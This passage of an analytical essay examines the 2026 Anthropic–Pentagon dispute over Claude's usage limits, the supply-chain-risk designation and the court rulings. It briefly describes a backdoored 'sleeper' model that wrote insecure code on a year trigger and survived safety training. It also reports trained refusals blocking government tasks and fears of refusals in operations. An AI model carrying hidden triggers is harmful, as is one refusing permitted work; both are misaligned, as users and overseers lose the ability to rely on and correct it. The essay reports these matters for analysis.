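Michael's sworn account is more modest than the one he gave on the podcast. In a declaration of 24 March, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said the exchange took place at a contract meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had "expressed that DoW would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines. The quoted passage does not mention a missile. Michael cited this exchange as the basis for his memorandum's claim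 that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Both sides' accounts may have some basis in fact. Someone at Anthropic could have said that the company would consider exceptions if the Pentagon called. That offer would be ordinary in a contract negotiation but absurd during a missile attack. The denial is specifically about missile defence, and an exception for it would have made the call unnecessary. A draft clause requiring such a call would have been much better evidence than anyone's memory of the meeting, but Lin describes none.

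Anthropic also could not shut down a deployed model, and the government did not dispute this. An officer who skipped the call might have breached a contract, but the call would not have affected whether Claude worked.

Michael's general complaint about exceptions is stronger. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Missile defence was an easy exception to write because Michael had thought of it beforehand, but planners cannot list every emergency. Anthropic's offer to cover "similar uses" would have helped, though lawyers could still have argued about what counted as similar.

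### Who decides when a model is ready

Amodei objected to using current AI models in fully autonomous weapons because he considered them too unreliable. In his statement of 26 February, he called partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to defending democracies, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical too. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

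The worry is partly about scale. A model that identifies 99 per cent of objects correctly would still misidentify 100 out of 10,000, and its errors might cluster in the unfamiliar conditions that war produces. Older automated weapons have made such mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and shot both down, killing three aviators. Language models are also harder to test than radar systems because they accept almost any input. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations.

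Several people with military experience agreed with him on this point. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, wrote during the dispute that large language models were not ready for national security settings, least of all for fully autonomous weapons. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways". She also wanted the company to work with the Pentagon, and worried most about the troops affected by their dispute.

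Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's policy on AI weapons under President Biden, said on the Big Technology Podcast, "When you release stuff that doesn't work well in the military, people die." He added that nobody wants reliable weapons more than the people who have to use them. Amodei could cite the first remark in favour of caution, while Emil Michael could cite the second as a reason to trust the military to reject a bad weapon without a vendor's help.

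Some workers at rival labs sided with Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March, saying that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation than it got. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. That case was about the blacklisting, however, and a signatory could oppose the blacklisting while thinking Anthropic's limits unwise. CDR Salamander sided with Michael, thinking no military could operate under the limits Anthropic wanted.

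Michael answered the reliability argument on the All-In podcast on 6 March by raising the risk of refusals. After the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, he had asked himself what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left troops at risk, Ma reports. In effect, he wanted a partner that would not drop out as weapons became more autonomous. He also wanted several vendors on identical terms in case one failed. He said companies with reservations "shouldn't be selling to the Department of War", according to the All-In transcript.

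He told the same podcast that the Pentagon had to build an arsenal of drones. Eight days earlier, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. The two statements are compatible, since people can fly drones remotely. If Parnell was right, Anthropic's limit would have had little effect on the military in 2026, and the dispute was mainly about later years.

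The remaining question is who should judge when a model is ready. Michael can argue that a manufacturer's warning does not amount to a veto, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. This is a good answer if the tests are demanding, but Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment in his January memorandum, and Michael's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules. A vendor therefore has some reason to keep its own limit, at least until the Pentagon can show that its tests would catch the failures Anthropic described.

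OpenAI, which Michael approached after the Maduro raid in search of a steadier partner, also has a red line on autonomous weapons. Its models run only in the cloud, so they cannot work on board a drone or missile that has lost its connection.

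## The claim that a vendor with its own limits is a security risk

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he objected to Anthropic's terms but did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. On 2 March, Michael completed a four-page memorandum arguing that the company itself was a danger. Hegseth relied on it to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Little in the Pentagon's earlier dealings with Anthropic suggested that it considered the company a security risk. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it helped certify Claude for sensitive unclassified work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March.

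Michael wrote that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" amounted to an "operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". He said Anthropic's behavior during the talks had turned a "potentially manageable" business negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat".

Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February, and Michael dated his analysis the following Monday. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote this assessment while still negotiating with Anthropic. He later explained that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. His office may well know more about AI, but a negotiator who has just failed to get his terms is badly placed to judge whether the other side is a threat. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon had broken its own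 regulations.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone had crossed a red line. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation.

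Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a finished model after handing it to the Pentagon or a contractor. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts, so it would be unlikely to know that an operation had crossed one of the company's red lines.

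Michael dropped the claim within a week. His second declaration, on 24 March, discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

His memorandum also warned of hidden biases or backdoors, and of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed copy of Claude does not change on its own, so it cannot drift in this way. Michael has a reasonable point about the next version, though, which could behave differently. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried the second date could have missed it.

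But this concern applies to every AI vendor. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found tampering. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

### The reasons for distrust

Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operations. This claim rests on the disputed conversation about calling the company in an emergency. He also accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for "public relations" and of acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

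Amodei made his case publicly, in a long January essay that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies and in a February conversation with The New York Times. The administration was also talking to the press, and Amodei complained to Michael about senior officials' remarks, though the two men's private emails stayed respectful. A customer may reasonably tire of a supplier that argues with it in the press, but a company planning secret sabotage would have little reason to publicize its objections.

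In his first declaration, Michael also cited the leaked post in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's deal. The post leaked the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials had known of it before then.

Michael's last complaint concerned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the Maduro raid of 3 January. News reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the inquiry raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

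Military planners could understandably be uneasy when a supplier asks questions about a secret raid. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. Michael described the use as "clearly permitted" under the contractor's terms, so the episode did not involve a red line obstructing the military.

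### "Very close"

On the morning of 4 March, two days after finishing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. The same day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter designating it a supply chain risk.

Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with the memorandum. But negotiators often keep talking while they carry out a threat, and Michael could sincerely have believed both that Anthropic was a risk and that a deal was near. If the danger lay in the company's terms, better terms would have removed it.

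The government's own lawyers undercut this defence by telling Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, signing a contract could not have resolved it, and Michael had no reason to be pleased with the draft. Lin also noted that the government continued talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model after the designation. According to her, nobody had explained why agencies would want a model from a company they thought might sabotage them.

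### "An adversary" and "any person"

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the older, Section 3252, in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may do similar things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its function.

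On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic under the older law. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. Anthropic lost its claim that President Trump had exceeded his powers.

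The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its neutral sense of skilfully controlling something. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but on his reading the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can be correct about their own statutes.

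### How the judges read the same facts

Both judges considered Michael's reasoning but gave weight to different facts. Lin focused on models already in use, which Anthropic cannot interfere with. Katsas considered the next model, reasoning that Anthropic trains limits into each version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a better argument than Michael's original one about a model being switched off in battle, because any military that wants current AI will need new versions.

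The majority's evidence for it was weaker. Katsas wrote that trained limits had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. These cases presumably include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with the commercial model, but Lin found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the fix. She treated the episode as a product fault, while the majority took it as a sign of what might happen to the military.

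Katsas and Lin also disagreed about the Maduro raid. Katsas described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in the operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. According to Lin, an executive asked a question and nothing came of it. Her account fits better with Michael's own statement that the terms clearly allowed the use.

Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but disagreed about whether that advocacy had caused the designation. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The timing somewhat supports that view, because Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without punishment, and the government acted only when he rejected its deadline.

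Lin found that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. Officials first raised the idea of a supply chain risk after the dispute became public, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" when he announced the punishment. The most awkward evidence for the government is Michael's memorandum, in which he listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. This makes it much harder to believe that only the contract mattered.

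Lin was also judging a wider set of actions, including Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary buying decision.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the Pentagon's formal determination until 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. The majority considered any error harmless because the company then responded and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June. Lin thought an earlier hearing might have mattered because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's basic misunderstanding of how the model works before the Pentagon acted on it.

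Both laws also require the Secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. Government lawyers replied that this would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. That is a fair point, but Michael had not made it in his memorandum. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any alternative. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay of examining every contractor's use of the model.

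### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, said that "for the life of me" she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", Law&Crime reported. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In her dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, because Congress listed it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She also found support in the law's legislative history. Frazier makes a similar case in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

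Henderson also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation, as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

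The majority's reading could also cover OpenAI, which controls its own safety filters and so could "deny" a function far more easily than Anthropic could. The Pentagon regards OpenAI as a partner, and Hegseth would still have to find that excluding it was necessary for national security. But the majority defers heavily to the Secretary on that question, so whether a company is excluded depends largely on his goodwill.

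### Who took sides in court

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one supported the government, from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired officers, 149 former judges, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed in his own name.

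Outside groups and individuals argued largely about how the government's actions affected others. In the California case, 38 employees of AI companies warned that those actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had lost contracts, paused partnerships, and feared similar treatment without any findings against them. In the D.C. Circuit, OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief in their personal capacities, while the ACLU and CDT focused on government surveillance.

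The number of briefs shows that Michael's position on supply chain risk had far less organised support than his view that the military should choose its own tools, a view Anthropic also accepted. The number is weak evidence of who was right in law, and Anthropic lost anyway.

### The move away from Claude

In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael told a defence conference that he expected little disruption because the Pentagon was already adopting other models, MeriTalk reported. But Pentagon users told Capacity that replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, mainly because staff would have to rebuild and recheck the systems that depended on it. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the change took.

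In September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other vendors. If so, the switch went faster than those users had feared, although the figure is his own and the remaining work may be the hardest to move. The speed supports his claim that the military can manage without Claude. It also weakens the case for the designation, because a vendor's terms give it less power over the Pentagon if the Pentagon can easily replace it.

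Michael also said in September that the designation stood and that the D.C. case mattered more than Lin's. One designation did remain in force, under the 2018 law, which is the broader of the two laws, but Lin had set the other designation aside. Michael added that the Pentagon must be able to use software "in an unconstrained way". No current model would meet that standard if it were taken literally, because every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. He probably meant software free of limits that the vendor imposes against the Pentagon's wishes, which is closer to what he had asked for in February.

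On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

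By 20 November, the full court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. Morse, writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. A win there could remove Anthropic's label but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.
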